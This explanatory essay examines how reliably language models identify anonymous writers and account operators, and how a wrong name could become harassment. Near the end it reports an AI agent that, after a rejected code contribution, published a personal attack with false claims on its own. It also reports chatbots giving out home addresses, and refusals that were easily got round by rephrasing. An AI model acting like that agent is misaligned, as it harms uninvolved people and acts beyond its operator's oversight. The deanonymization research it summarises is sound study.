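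Piper suspects that the models choose a name first and invent the reasons afterwards. If so, those reasons are no better evidence than the Throckmorton science centre, which Donald Foster found after he had settled on Steven Hatfill.

A chatbot can also give true reasons for a wrong name. Desai and colleagues took factual claims from four models' explanations of who had written anonymous peer reviews, and used a model with web search to check 5,414 of them. It found support for 96%, yet each of the four models identified the right reviewer less than half the time. A user who confirms every fact in an explanation therefore learns very little about whether the name is right.

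### Other people's results

The columnist Megan McArdle gave Claude shorter and shorter passages of her writing to see how little text it needed to identify her as the author. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), Claude needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years earlier, 1,132 words of a science-fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of the eulogy she gave for her mother. She had removed some of the most specific details from the eulogy, but it may still have contained more clues about her life than the novels did.

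In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet. Claude reliably named him from two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly mentioned online. But his prompt first told Claude that it had consistently identified him before, which narrowed the candidates to people whose writing it could recognise. He couldn't get Claude to name him from that introduction alone, so the paragraphs also contributed.

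Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers replicated the finding with part of his 2019 book. This test is much weaker because the book may have been in Claude's training data.

Mills reports in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Claude couldn't name him from the full text of a published post, even though he has blogged for over ten years and had accidentally left his blog's title in the text. One of his readers, an academic with hundreds of pages of technical writing online, reported that Claude was hopeless at identifying the reader's travel writing. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised another blogger from three short passages, but none named him when he then gave them four of his old college application drafts, so Piper's result with her own essay may be unusual.

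When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Stevens found that it refused the task much more often than the previous version and never named him when it did guess. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has lost the ability to identify an author or has learned not to use it.

### Thousands of texts

Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* called the early reports "anecdata". In November 2026 Desai and colleagues published a much larger test, in which models saw a single text and had no web search or list of candidates. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' identities were never public, so the model can't have memorised them.

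Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, up from 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months before. Usernames are usually pseudonyms, so a correct answer doesn't by itself reveal anyone's legal name. Mills had thought identifying ordinary people might be a month or a decade away. By November, Fable 5.2 had recognised 26% of the 860 Reddit users in the test at least once.

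The researchers told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, so many of the answers were poor guesses. Fable 5.2's stated confidence helps identify these guesses. On the public texts, it reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Since only 27% of all its answers were right, about 93% of the less confident ones must have been wrong. A user who asks only for a name doesn't see the model's confidence. Some other models' stated confidence is less reliable. Wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of all answers from Fable 5.2, compared with 3.3% from Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

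Asking a chatbot again is a limited check because its repeated answers are not independent evidence. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same answer every time for about 33% of them and the right answer every time for 25%, so it repeated the same wrong answer five times for as many as 8%.

Models rarely refuse to answer, though how often they do depends on the product. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the API.

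### The pull towards well-known writers

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. The essay *Truesight* argues that knowing who is writing helps greatly with this. The model therefore learns to connect writing styles with people, but it can name only people who appear in its training text or whom it can find through a search. This suggests the hypothesis that, when it is wrong, it tends to credit an obscure author's work to a better-known writer with a similar style.

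If a post fits one famous columnist and 200 obscure people equally well, the chance that the columnist wrote it is 1 in 201, but she may be the only one of them the model can name.

Piper's results with her friends fit this hypothesis. She gave Claude some messages by a close friend who has little writing online, and it named two other members of the same chat group, one of them Piper. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper found this uncannily close. Mills thinks Claude was substituting the best-known person in her friend's niche. Both may be right, since a model could recognise a group's shared habits without telling its members apart. But a wrong name from the right group can be more dangerous than a random one, because people who know the group will find it easier to believe.

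In an online discussion of Piper's article, one user reported that Claude had confidently credited their most-read blog post to Piper. Another said Claude had attributed their unpublished fiction to the novelists Greg Egan and China Miéville, but had correctly identified the user from unpublished blog posts about the stories.

The wrong answers that name Piper have another possible explanation. A reader of her article pointed out that she has played this guessing game with many chatbots. If Claude's training data included accounts of it, Claude may have learned that "Kelsey Piper" is a good answer when someone asks who wrote a text. That can't explain why it recognised McArdle, but it might make Claude name Piper too often. Someone could test this by giving Claude texts by people who write like her and counting how often it names her.

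Larger studies support part of the hypothesis. Berman, Chang and colleagues (*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked who wrote each one. The models did better with more famous authors, but even the best models were right only about a quarter of the time. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate how well they knew each writer, given only the name. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 out of 3, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Reddit users, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success better than the users' posting frequency did.

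These results show that models often fail to name obscure authors, but they don't show whose names the models give instead. The best evidence on that question comes from texts written by AI. When Desai and colleagues asked which company's model had written a text, Fable 5.2 was almost always right about texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of the time about texts from eight other companies' models. Two weaker models answered Anthropic or OpenAI for nearly everything. Some of the confusion may reflect a real resemblance, because several companies have reportedly trained their models on output from Claude or GPT. But in most cases where a model wrongly credited a text to Claude, it cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing, so it had apparently defaulted to a familiar name. Models may well do the same with people, though the evidence for that is mostly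 anecdotal.

Subject matter can also bias an answer towards well-known people. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 new papers and asked it to name two researchers who worked on each problem. At least one of the two was an author for 53% of the papers. For the other 47%, neither was, and someone trying to unmask an anonymous specialist could easily suspect them wrongly.

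### Why the reports sound so reliable

The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a collection of links on the subject, includes several titles to the effect that Claude can identify a particular person. A list about an ability naturally collects successes, and people rarely write about a chatbot failing to recognise them, so the directory can't be used to estimate a success rate.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people try the test. A model correctly identifies 80% of the 50 well-known writers among them and 2% of the other 950, for a total of 59 successes. If half of the people it identifies write about the result, and 1 in 50 of the rest do, readers will see about 30 successes and 19 failures, which suggests a success rate of 61% when the actual rate is 6%.

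The stories also tend to become more impressive as others repeat them. Semafor wrote that Claude had named Piper from 150-word snippets each time, though it had needed about 500 words of the novel. The writer of FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, was too scared to try the test and decided to "assume it works".

The people running these tests already knew the answer. McArdle could keep shortening a passage until Claude failed, then report the shortest one that had worked. Stevens could tell at once whether a prompt had succeeded. Someone trying to unmask a stranger can't check the answer this way. If they ask for ten names, at least nine will be wrong, and they won't know which. If they already suspect a colleague, they may keep rephrasing the question until the colleague's name appears, then treat it as an independent finding.

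The author of an anonymous post may also be trying to mislead. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. For 45% of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated. Someone could therefore have a chatbot write an abusive post in another person's style, and a chatbot might later name that person as the author. The researchers used the same model for both steps, so it isn't clear how often an imitation would fool a different model or a human reader.

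## How often language models name the wrong person: the 2026 deanonymization experiments

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models could work out who ran online accounts, mostly using accounts whose operators the researchers already knew. In the largest test with web access, the model named the right person for 226 of 338 accounts and the wrong person for 25. These experiments included a separate count of wrong names, unlike the informal author-guessing tests that Semafor reported, so they help estimate how often such a system would accuse someone uninvolved.

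### Twenty-five wrong names

The 338 accounts were on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and each operator had publicly linked the account to a LinkedIn profile. A language model summarised each account's posts, removing details that would have led directly to the operator, such as web addresses and usernames, but keeping vaguer clues such as interests and institutions. An agent (a language model that runs web searches and chooses what to search for next) then tried to identify each operator.

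On Hacker News, 90% of the names the agent gave were correct (its precision), and it correctly identified 67% of the identifiable people (its recall). The researchers also ran the agent on two small groups of Reddit users with known identities and on interviews about AI that scientists had given to Anthropic's automated interviewer.

| People to identify | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Precision |
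|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

The published Hacker News counts don't account for one user. The agent's precision looks much worse for the academics than for the programmers, but the agent gave only 18 names for the academics, so its true precision for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%.

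The scientists are the only people in the table who were really anonymous, so the researchers had no list of correct names to check against. Instead, they compared each transcript with the academic profile the agent had found, and counted a name as wrong if the two contradicted each other. A wrong name could pass that check if it belonged to a scientist with a similar project, and Lermen and colleagues accept that they can't fully verify the result.

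### Ninety-nine per cent precision

A second system, which had no web access, searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. The system summarised the profiles, drew up a shortlist of similar accounts, had language models compare them, and gave each proposed match a confidence score. The researchers could then ignore matches that scored below a chosen threshold.

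At the threshold that gave 99% precision, the system correctly matched 45.1% of the people, which works out to about 445 right matches and 4 or 5 wrong ones. A method adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous film ratings correctly matched 0.1%.

Because there are so few errors, the recall figure is sensitive to each one. The paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what seems to be the same task, and a few wrong matches with high scores could account for the difference.

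Lowering the threshold until precision fell to 90% raised recall to 54.2%. That works out to about 90 more correct matches and 55 more wrong ones, so about 62% of the additional matches were correct. A system whose matches are 90% correct overall can be much less reliable about the people who only just pass its threshold.

A strict threshold does help when the evidence is weak. In another test, the system had to match 9,781 Reddit users across film forums using only what they had written about films. At 99% precision, it matched 2.8% of them and named nobody for most of the others.

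### When the right person isn't there

Every Hacker News user in these tests had a LinkedIn profile to find. In a real search, the operator may have left no public trace, and then any name the system gives is wrong. Lermen and colleagues use three rates to separate these situations:

- T is how often the system names the right person when that person is in the candidate pool. It is the same as recall.
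- M is how often it names the wrong person even though the right one is in the pool.
- F is how often it names someone when the right person is absent.

If π is the share of personas whose operators are in the pool, then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

The top of the fraction is the number of correct names, and the bottom is the total number of names. For the Hacker News agent, T was 0.67 and M was 0.074. The experiment couldn't measure F because no operator was absent, so this illustration uses 0.074 for F as well.

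If the agent investigates 1,000 personas and 100 of their operators are in the pool, it names 67 of those operators correctly and gives the wrong name for about 7 others. It also names about 67 uninvolved people for the 900 personas whose operators are absent. Precision falls from 90% to 48%, although the agent is no less capable. If only 1 operator in 100 is in the pool, precision falls to 8%.

The assumed value of F may be too low. When the operator was in the pool, the agent usually found them, which left it fewer chances to name someone else. In the 111 recorded cases where it didn't find the operator, it gave a wrong name 25 times. If it gives a wrong name equally often when the operator is absent from the pool, F would be about 0.225. A more cautious system might have an F of 0.01. The table shows precision under all three assumptions.

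| Share of operators in the pool (π) | F = 0.01 | F = 0.074 | F = 0.225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| 10% | 80% | 48% | 24% |
| 1% | 39% | 8% | 3% |

Nobody has measured π for the questions people ask chatbots. For an agent with web access, the pool is roughly everyone with enough information online for the agent to recognise them. An anonymous poster who has otherwise kept off the web isn't in the pool, so the agent can mistakenly name someone who is, such as a person with a detailed professional profile.

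### One persona in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues measured F in a different test, with a more encouraging result. They split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part, separated by a year, and treated the two parts as different accounts. The system then had to match earlier parts to a pool of 10,000 later ones. About 5,000 of the earlier parts had a match in the pool, and another 5,000 had none.

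Using the formula, the researchers estimated that a strict enough threshold would keep precision at 90% and recall at about 9%, even if only 1 persona in 10,000 had a match. This is good evidence that a system can still give useful answers when matches are rare, provided it answers only when the evidence is exceptionally strong.

The figure for 1 in 10,000 is less certain than it looks. By the same formula, it requires F to be at most about one in a million, but the test had only about 5,000 personas without a match. A single wrong name among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%, so the published estimate implies that none of them passed the threshold.

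Finding no errors in 5,000 cases is impressive but statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, precision would be around 85% if 1 persona in 10 had a match, 56% if 1 in 100 did, and between 1% and 2% if 1 in 10,000 did. Lermen and colleagues note that such estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

A system this strict would also be nearly useless to someone with a particular target. At 9% recall, if 1 persona in 10,000 has a match, it would have to process about 110,000 personas to produce one correct name.

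### What a chatbot user is missing

The researchers could set a threshold because they had thousands of cases with known answers and could see which scores went with mistakes. Someone who pastes a stranger's posts into a chatbot has no such threshold and can't set one this way, because they have only one persona and don't know who is behind it.

In the test with split Reddit histories, the language model that compared the shortlisted candidates had to give the number of the best match and could not answer that none fitted. The system could abstain only because a later step discarded matches that scored below a threshold. A chatbot user may receive the equivalent of that best match without this filtering.

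The most accurate version of the system also ranked its proposed matches against one another in a tournament. This needs a large batch of personas, so Lermen and colleagues consider it infeasible for someone trying to identify a single user.

A strict threshold also gives users a reason to get around it. At 9% recall, the system gives no correct name for 91% of the people it could have identified. Someone who badly wants a name will probably see that as a failure and ask again, or ask for the most likely person, which removes any protection the threshold gave.

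### Do the error rates carry over to real accounts?

Lermen and colleagues admit that their test profiles were probably easier to match than average. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and two parts of one account tend to resemble each other. Recall may therefore be lower on real anonymous accounts. But they argue that the false-positive rate should stay about the same, because a well-calibrated system with less evidence should abstain instead of guessing more.

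The researchers' own small experiments gave mixed results. The agent identified far fewer of the Reddit users discussing careers than of the Hacker News users, and it also gave fewer wrong names (1 for 36 people), as a cautious system should. But for the Reddit academics, it gave 5 wrong names for 25 people. These groups are too small to settle whether the agent is cautious.

A larger test supports the claim but also shows its limits. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. A language model used facts from each person's web pages to write an invented interview, and the researchers removed the names. They used 15 combinations of model and settings to try to identify the people.

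When the models reported high confidence, 90% of the names they gave for professors were right, compared with 48% for actors. Both groups had roughly 6 or 7 confident wrong names per 100 interviews. The accuracy rates differed because the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors.

The false-positive rate can therefore stay the same from one group to another while precision roughly halves. Lermen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a name from their system is likely to be correct "independent of the setting", because under their own formula precision also depends on how many people the system can find.

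The false-positive rate may depend on how many similar people are in the pool. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave language models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. When the four wrong candidates worked in unrelated fields, the models narrowed the list to an average of 1.8 suspects, which included the real author 84% of the time. In the hardest version, the wrong candidates were experts on closely related topics, and the models kept 2.8 suspects on average and included the real author only 51% of the time. The average number of uninvolved suspects per paper therefore rose from about one to more than two. The models were fairly old, but newer ones are likely to face the same problem when a persona belongs to a small profession whose members resemble one another.

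### How far to trust a model's confidence

A user without a threshold could ask the model to rate its confidence in each name. Across the six strongest set-ups with web search in Wen and Li's experiment, 18–45% of all names were correct, compared with 89–97% of names the models marked as "high" or "very high" confidence. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because a model could list several people for one interview, and at most one could be right. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, listed 2,087 candidates for the 822 interviews.

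The same confidence label means different things from different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it reported "very high" confidence, but only 44% of the time when it reported "high" confidence. For the six strongest set-ups, the difference in accuracy between the two labels was 7 to 22 percentage points. A user who has learned to trust "high" confidence from one chatbot could easily be misled by the same label from another.

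Web search can also change how reliable a confidence label is. Without search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gave far fewer high-confidence names, and more than 93% of those were still right. DeepSeek V4 Flash instead gave high-confidence labels to 61% of its candidates without search, up from 15% with it, and the accuracy of its "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%. A user may not notice whether a chatbot has searched the web before it answers.

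Models' stated confidence percentages also don't reliably match their accuracy. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident on public texts, with an average stated confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average confidence of the five models tested, but it named the right reviewer for only 5.4% of the anonymous conference reviews.

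Research on other tasks suggests that models are often better at ranking their answers than at estimating how likely each one is to be correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only 10%. It did better on the problems it had rated more likely, solving 3 of the 8 to which it had given a chance of 80–89% and 2 of the 42 to which it had given 50–59%.

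More accurate models don't always report their confidence more reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and the most accurate model was not the one whose stated confidence best matched its accuracy. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse on confidence than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its actual chance of being right. Naming a stranger is a very different task from answering multiple-choice questions, so these results are a reason to test each model, but they don't measure how often it will accuse the wrong person.

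### How often models decline to name anyone

How often a model abstains depends heavily on its instructions. Lermen and colleagues let their agent abstain, and it named nobody for about a quarter of the Hacker News users and 72% of the Reddit users discussing careers. When Desai and colleagues asked for a best guess every time, Fable 5.2 named nobody for only 6.9% of the documents and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%. The tasks were different, but the instruction probably explains much of the gap, and a chatbot user who asks "Who wrote this?" is also asking for a name.

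Fable 5.2 refused in writing or concluded that the author was anonymous in 162 responses. Only 50 of these mentioned privacy or the danger of a wrong attribution. Most of the others cited a lack of evidence, which is also a good reason to abstain.

The same tests included 770 published peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. These texts contained little of the reviewers' own style, and the models named the right reviewer for only 1–4% of them. A careful system would have abstained on nearly all of them, but the models rarely abstained, so they must have named the wrong person for most.

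Models take some account of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in all four models tested, the confidence a model states and the probability it internally assigns to an answer both help predict when it will abstain. But a model can abstain more often when it is unsure and still abstain far too rarely. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models may not adjust for the risk of being wrong when deciding whether to answer.

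A model that abstains more sometimes looks worse in a test. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave two models a few noisy film ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users had made them. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time. Claude often did not choose between several plausible candidates, whereas GPT-5 chose using weak clues, such as slightly closer dates.

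GPT-5's approach was better for this test because the right user was always in the pool. If that user had been missing, breaking the tie would have produced a wrong name, and Claude's failure to choose would have been correct. Tests that always include the right user can't penalise this overconfidence, and developers who rely on them may end up rewarding it.

Telling a model not to identify anyone has uneven effects. Wen and Li gave 12 set-ups this instruction and the same 143 interviews, and the models still named someone in 727 of 1,716 attempts. Based on the published accuracy figures, about 370 of those 727 attempts included the right name, and the other 357 or so named only uninvolved people.

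The instruction worked worst on the least accurate models. The four set-ups that had identified the fewest people beforehand still named someone in 122 to 139 of the 143 interviews, and they accounted for almost 90% of the attempts that named only the wrong people. GPT-4.1 Mini without web search named someone in 122 interviews and was right in 9. Some stronger models, including Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, named someone less often and were right every time. These interviews were also relatively easy, since at least one set-up had already identified the person in each.

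### Checking a name without an answer key

Real attempts to identify someone have no answer key, so people have to check names in other ways. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and counted an identification only if they could corroborate it from public sources. They confirmed 10. They didn't report how many wrong names the agent gave for the other 30, so its precision can't be calculated.

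Corroboration also proves little if it only repeats the clues that led the agent to the name, such as a job or a town. A useful check has to involve something the agent didn't use to find the person.

Running the search again can expose some mistakes. Before building their own test, Wen and Li ran a model on 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic's collection, which also included people outside science. The model confidently named a person in 61 of them. In another 60, it confidently identified the published dataset instead, and a second attempt produced a name for 11 of those. The researchers then repeated the search up to four times for all 72 interviews and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Only 42 names met that standard. The other 30 weren't necessarily wrong, but a user who asked once could have received a confident answer that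 the model didn't reliably reproduce.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), repeated searches disagreed in at most 2 of 17 cases, but none of the people concerned had confirmed the names.

Models may also keep naming the same person despite evidence against it. When the right person appeared in Wen and Li's search results but a model did not choose them, it usually named a specific wrong person instead of leaving the question open. In another part of the experiment, the researchers replaced true details in the interviews with plausible false ones. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept their original candidate.

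Dismissing the contradictions often worked in that test, because the researchers had planted them and the rest of the interview still pointed to the right person. In a real search, a detail that doesn't fit may be the only sign that the model has named the wrong person, so dismissing it could leave the mistake uncorrected.

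## From a chatbot's wrong answer to harassment, and what an assistant can do

An anonymous account has spent a year criticising restaurants, garages and shops in a town of 80,000 people. Its operator has mentioned an old job in a kitchen, two children at school and a flat near the river. Three residents fit these details. One of them, a bookkeeper, has a web page that describes her early jobs, her work for a parents' association and the part of town where she sees clients. The operator is one of the other two, who have left almost nothing online.

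The town is invented. Most of the steps that could lead from the bookkeeper's web page to threats against her have happened to real people, and the rest are inferred from how chatbots and their users behave. Neither the Cindy Steinberg case nor the Steve Grove case included every step.

### One question and one person to find

After a bad review, a restaurant owner pastes twenty of the reviewer's posts into a chatbot and asks, "Who runs this account?" He assumes that one person runs it and that the posts are enough to identify that person. A careful reply would challenge both assumptions. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). But chatbots tend to accept the premise of a question like his. When Desai and colleagues asked for a best guess, the models rarely withheld a name.

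The chatbot searches the web and finds the bookkeeper. If the three residents are equally likely to run the account, the chance that she does is 1 in 3. Her web page doesn't raise that chance, because having a page about one's bookkeeping business has nothing to do with reviewing restaurants anonymously. But the chatbot has found only one person who fits every clue, so it may well put the chance much higher.

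This step is partly an inference, because the evidence that models' wrong answers tend to name people with a public presence is mostly anecdotal. The bias is hard to avoid when a model searches the web, since people who have left no trace online can't appear in the results.

The chatbot then explains its choice. It might note that the account often complains about hidden charges, which a bookkeeper would notice, and that her page mentions a summer job in a hotel kitchen. If she had been a florist, it could have cited the account's remarks about how restaurants look. The restaurant owner can check each fact about her and will find them all true. This step is well documented, since many of the wrong names in the peer-review test by Desai and colleagues came with accurate supporting facts.

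### From an answer to a rumour

The chatbot may have added that this was a guess. The restaurant owner posts her name in a local online group and writes that AI has worked out who runs the account, but leaves out the caveat. He may not mean to deceive anyone, because people get used to skipping a chatbot's warnings, as they do small print. It is an inference that he would drop the caveat, but some people who shared the face Grok invented after the Minneapolis shooting didn't mention that AI had made it.

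Some sceptical neighbours ask the chatbot themselves, get the same name, and tell the group. If two hundred matching answers all come from the same model and the same web page, the chance that the bookkeeper runs the account is still 1 in 3, even though the agreement feels like confirmation. Models sometimes repeat the same wrong name, as the repeated runs on Reddit comments showed. Neighbours who ask "Is it the bookkeeper?" also put her name into the conversation, which makes the chatbot more likely to repeat it.

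Within a few days, the chatbot's web search may find the group's posts. It can then cite them as a source for the name, even though the name came from the chatbot. This loop is an inference, and the nearest documented behaviour is Grok's tendency to follow earlier posts in a thread, which xAI admitted after the Cindy Steinberg case. A better model wouldn't necessarily break the loop, because the posts would still be online.

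Techdirt expects people to use such guesses even when they are unreliable, because they are quick and inexpensive and can suggest where to investigate further. This is reasonable if the investigator is prepared to drop the name if it doesn't hold up. In a local group, the more likely result is that forty people look up the bookkeeper who was named.

### An address and then threats

Someone in the group now wants to know where she lives. In December 2025, Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as simple as a name followed by the word "address". *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for four others. At least some of the home addresses came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. One search also produced the names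 of several family members, including children.

Sherman asked four other chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI all refused, at least at first. He didn't name anyone, so we don't know how they would have responded to the bookkeeper's name. Two of the refusals were easy to get around. Gemini named several people-search websites when he asked where else he might look. ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear, and listed ten data brokers when he asked for the top ten. Sherman acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would also lead people to these companies, and he puts most of the blame on the brokers for selling the information.

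Wrongly identifying someone is much more dangerous when their correct address is also available. Grok could have given the bookkeeper's correct address to someone who was angry with her by mistake.

In earlier cases, a gun-shop owner named Steven Grove and the Brown student whom X users accused in 2025 both reported threats. They were accused of killing people, and strangers would presumably be less angry about restaurant reviews. But the bookkeeper's neighbours and clients are among those who now suspect her, and they can do her a lot of damage without threatening her, for example if a restaurant that employs her finds another bookkeeper.

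Eventually someone shows that she couldn't have written several of the reviews, and the group's administrator deletes the thread and posts a correction. In the Sunil Tripathi case, false tweets far outnumbered corrections, even though the authorities named the real bombers within hours. The town has no comparable authority to announce who runs the restaurant account.

Chatbots probably make corrections harder in another way, though this too is an inference. Anyone can see who took part in a public thread, but neither the bookkeeper nor the administrator can tell who got her name in a private conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot won't send those people a correction, and the bookkeeper may first learn about the conversations when a client cancels.

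### An agent that published by itself

The restaurant owner had to decide to post the name, but an AI agent with its own blog can post without a person making that decision. In 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who reviewed code for matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, rejected a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally.

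The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the operator's account, which denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment and said that most of the instructions were five to ten words long. When the agent reported other people's questions, the operator usually told it to answer them itself. When it reported negative feedback about the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running for six days after the post.

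Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's request, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, has an obvious reason to play down their role, and could have sent the agent messages throughout.

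This wasn't a wrongful attribution, since the agent correctly identified who had made the decision it attacked. But if the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, software can now research a named person, write a piece about them containing what he calls obvious factual hallucinations, and publish it before any human reads it. An agent set up to run a local news blog could do the same to the bookkeeper, though this extrapolates from one case.

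The agent's configuration file included a rule against leaking private information, but such a rule doesn't stop false claims, because they don't leak anything. The same line included an instruction not to be an asshole, which should have ruled out the attack but evidently didn't prevent it.

The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. In the invented town, one company's model could search for people who fit the clues and another's could write the accusation. The second company might see only a request to turn some notes into a blog post.

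An unknown person's software had targeted Shambaugh, so he had more reason than most people to want to know who ran it. He found clues that narrowed down the operator's location and demographic group, but he wrote on The Shamblog that he wouldn't share them because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. Instead he asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, where it had submitted its code, to keep the account as a public record. The agent stopped being active on GitHub, and Shambaugh had not exposed anyone who happened to fit his clues.

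### Rules about privacy and rules about falsehood

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version told models not to respond to requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if it was available somewhere online. This was a root-level rule, so neither users nor developers could override it. The examples were about contact details, such as a mayor's personal phone number, and none was about who runs an anonymous account.

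Such a rule protects the bookkeeper if the model applies it to the question, because the operator's identity is private and the model will refuse to name anyone. But a model might instead draft an answer and then check it for private information. It would find only her name, her profession and some facts from her own web page, all of which are public. The draft is harmful because it falsely identifies her as the operator, and a privacy check isn't designed to catch false claims.

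Elsewhere in the 2025 document, OpenAI did warn that an assistant could make a mistake in carrying out a task, for example by sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", which social media might then amplify. The remedies included trying to avoid factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty. These are sensible but weaker than a refusal, and the restaurant owner can delete any caveat before he posts the name.

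Two other provisions in the 2025 text could even have helped the rumour spread. OpenAI asked its models to support personal data with citations when possible, and a link to the local group would look like support. It also let them transform private information supplied by a user. The example was turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet, but a user could also paste in the thread about the bookkeeper and ask for a summary. An accurate summary would repeat the accusation, so the model would at least need to make clear that nobody had produced any evidence for it.

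On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

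These values give a model good reasons not to name the bookkeeper, since she is affected and it is easy to foresee that an angry restaurant owner will repeat her name. The values cover false names as well as private facts, which is an improvement on a privacy rule alone. But each model has to infer that they apply to a casual question about a local account. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

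The more specific changes seem to be mainly about keeping secrets. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when it explains what root-level rules are for. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of the new examples. ChatGPT must not mention a user's pregnancy in an email to colleagues about changing restaurants, or a friend's recent sobriety in his birthday invitation. In both examples the information is true and ChatGPT already has it, whereas in the bookkeeper's case the chatbot has no such information and answers anyway.

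OpenAI did not change its most basic commitments, which it calls red-line principles. One of them is to protect individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, that protects only people who are talking to the chatbot, so it covers the restaurant owner but not the bookkeeper. A broader reading would include the bookkeeper, and OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding an example about someone outside the conversation.

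Another change that matters for agents is that controlling the side effects of an action, formerly a root-level principle, is now a user-level one that users can explicitly override. thezvi regrets the demotion but cites Claude Opus's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. For an agent that writes a local blog, the side effects include what happens to the people it writes about, who have no say in what its user allows.

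xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXSI, has a policy that does address falsehood. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August 14, bans doxing and defamation, and also bans depicting a person in a defamatory manner or "portraying them in a false light". The last of these fits the bookkeeper's case well. But the policy governs the people who use Grok and doesn't tell Grok how to answer. If Grok gave the restaurant owner her name and he published it, he could lose his account for believing the company's own product.

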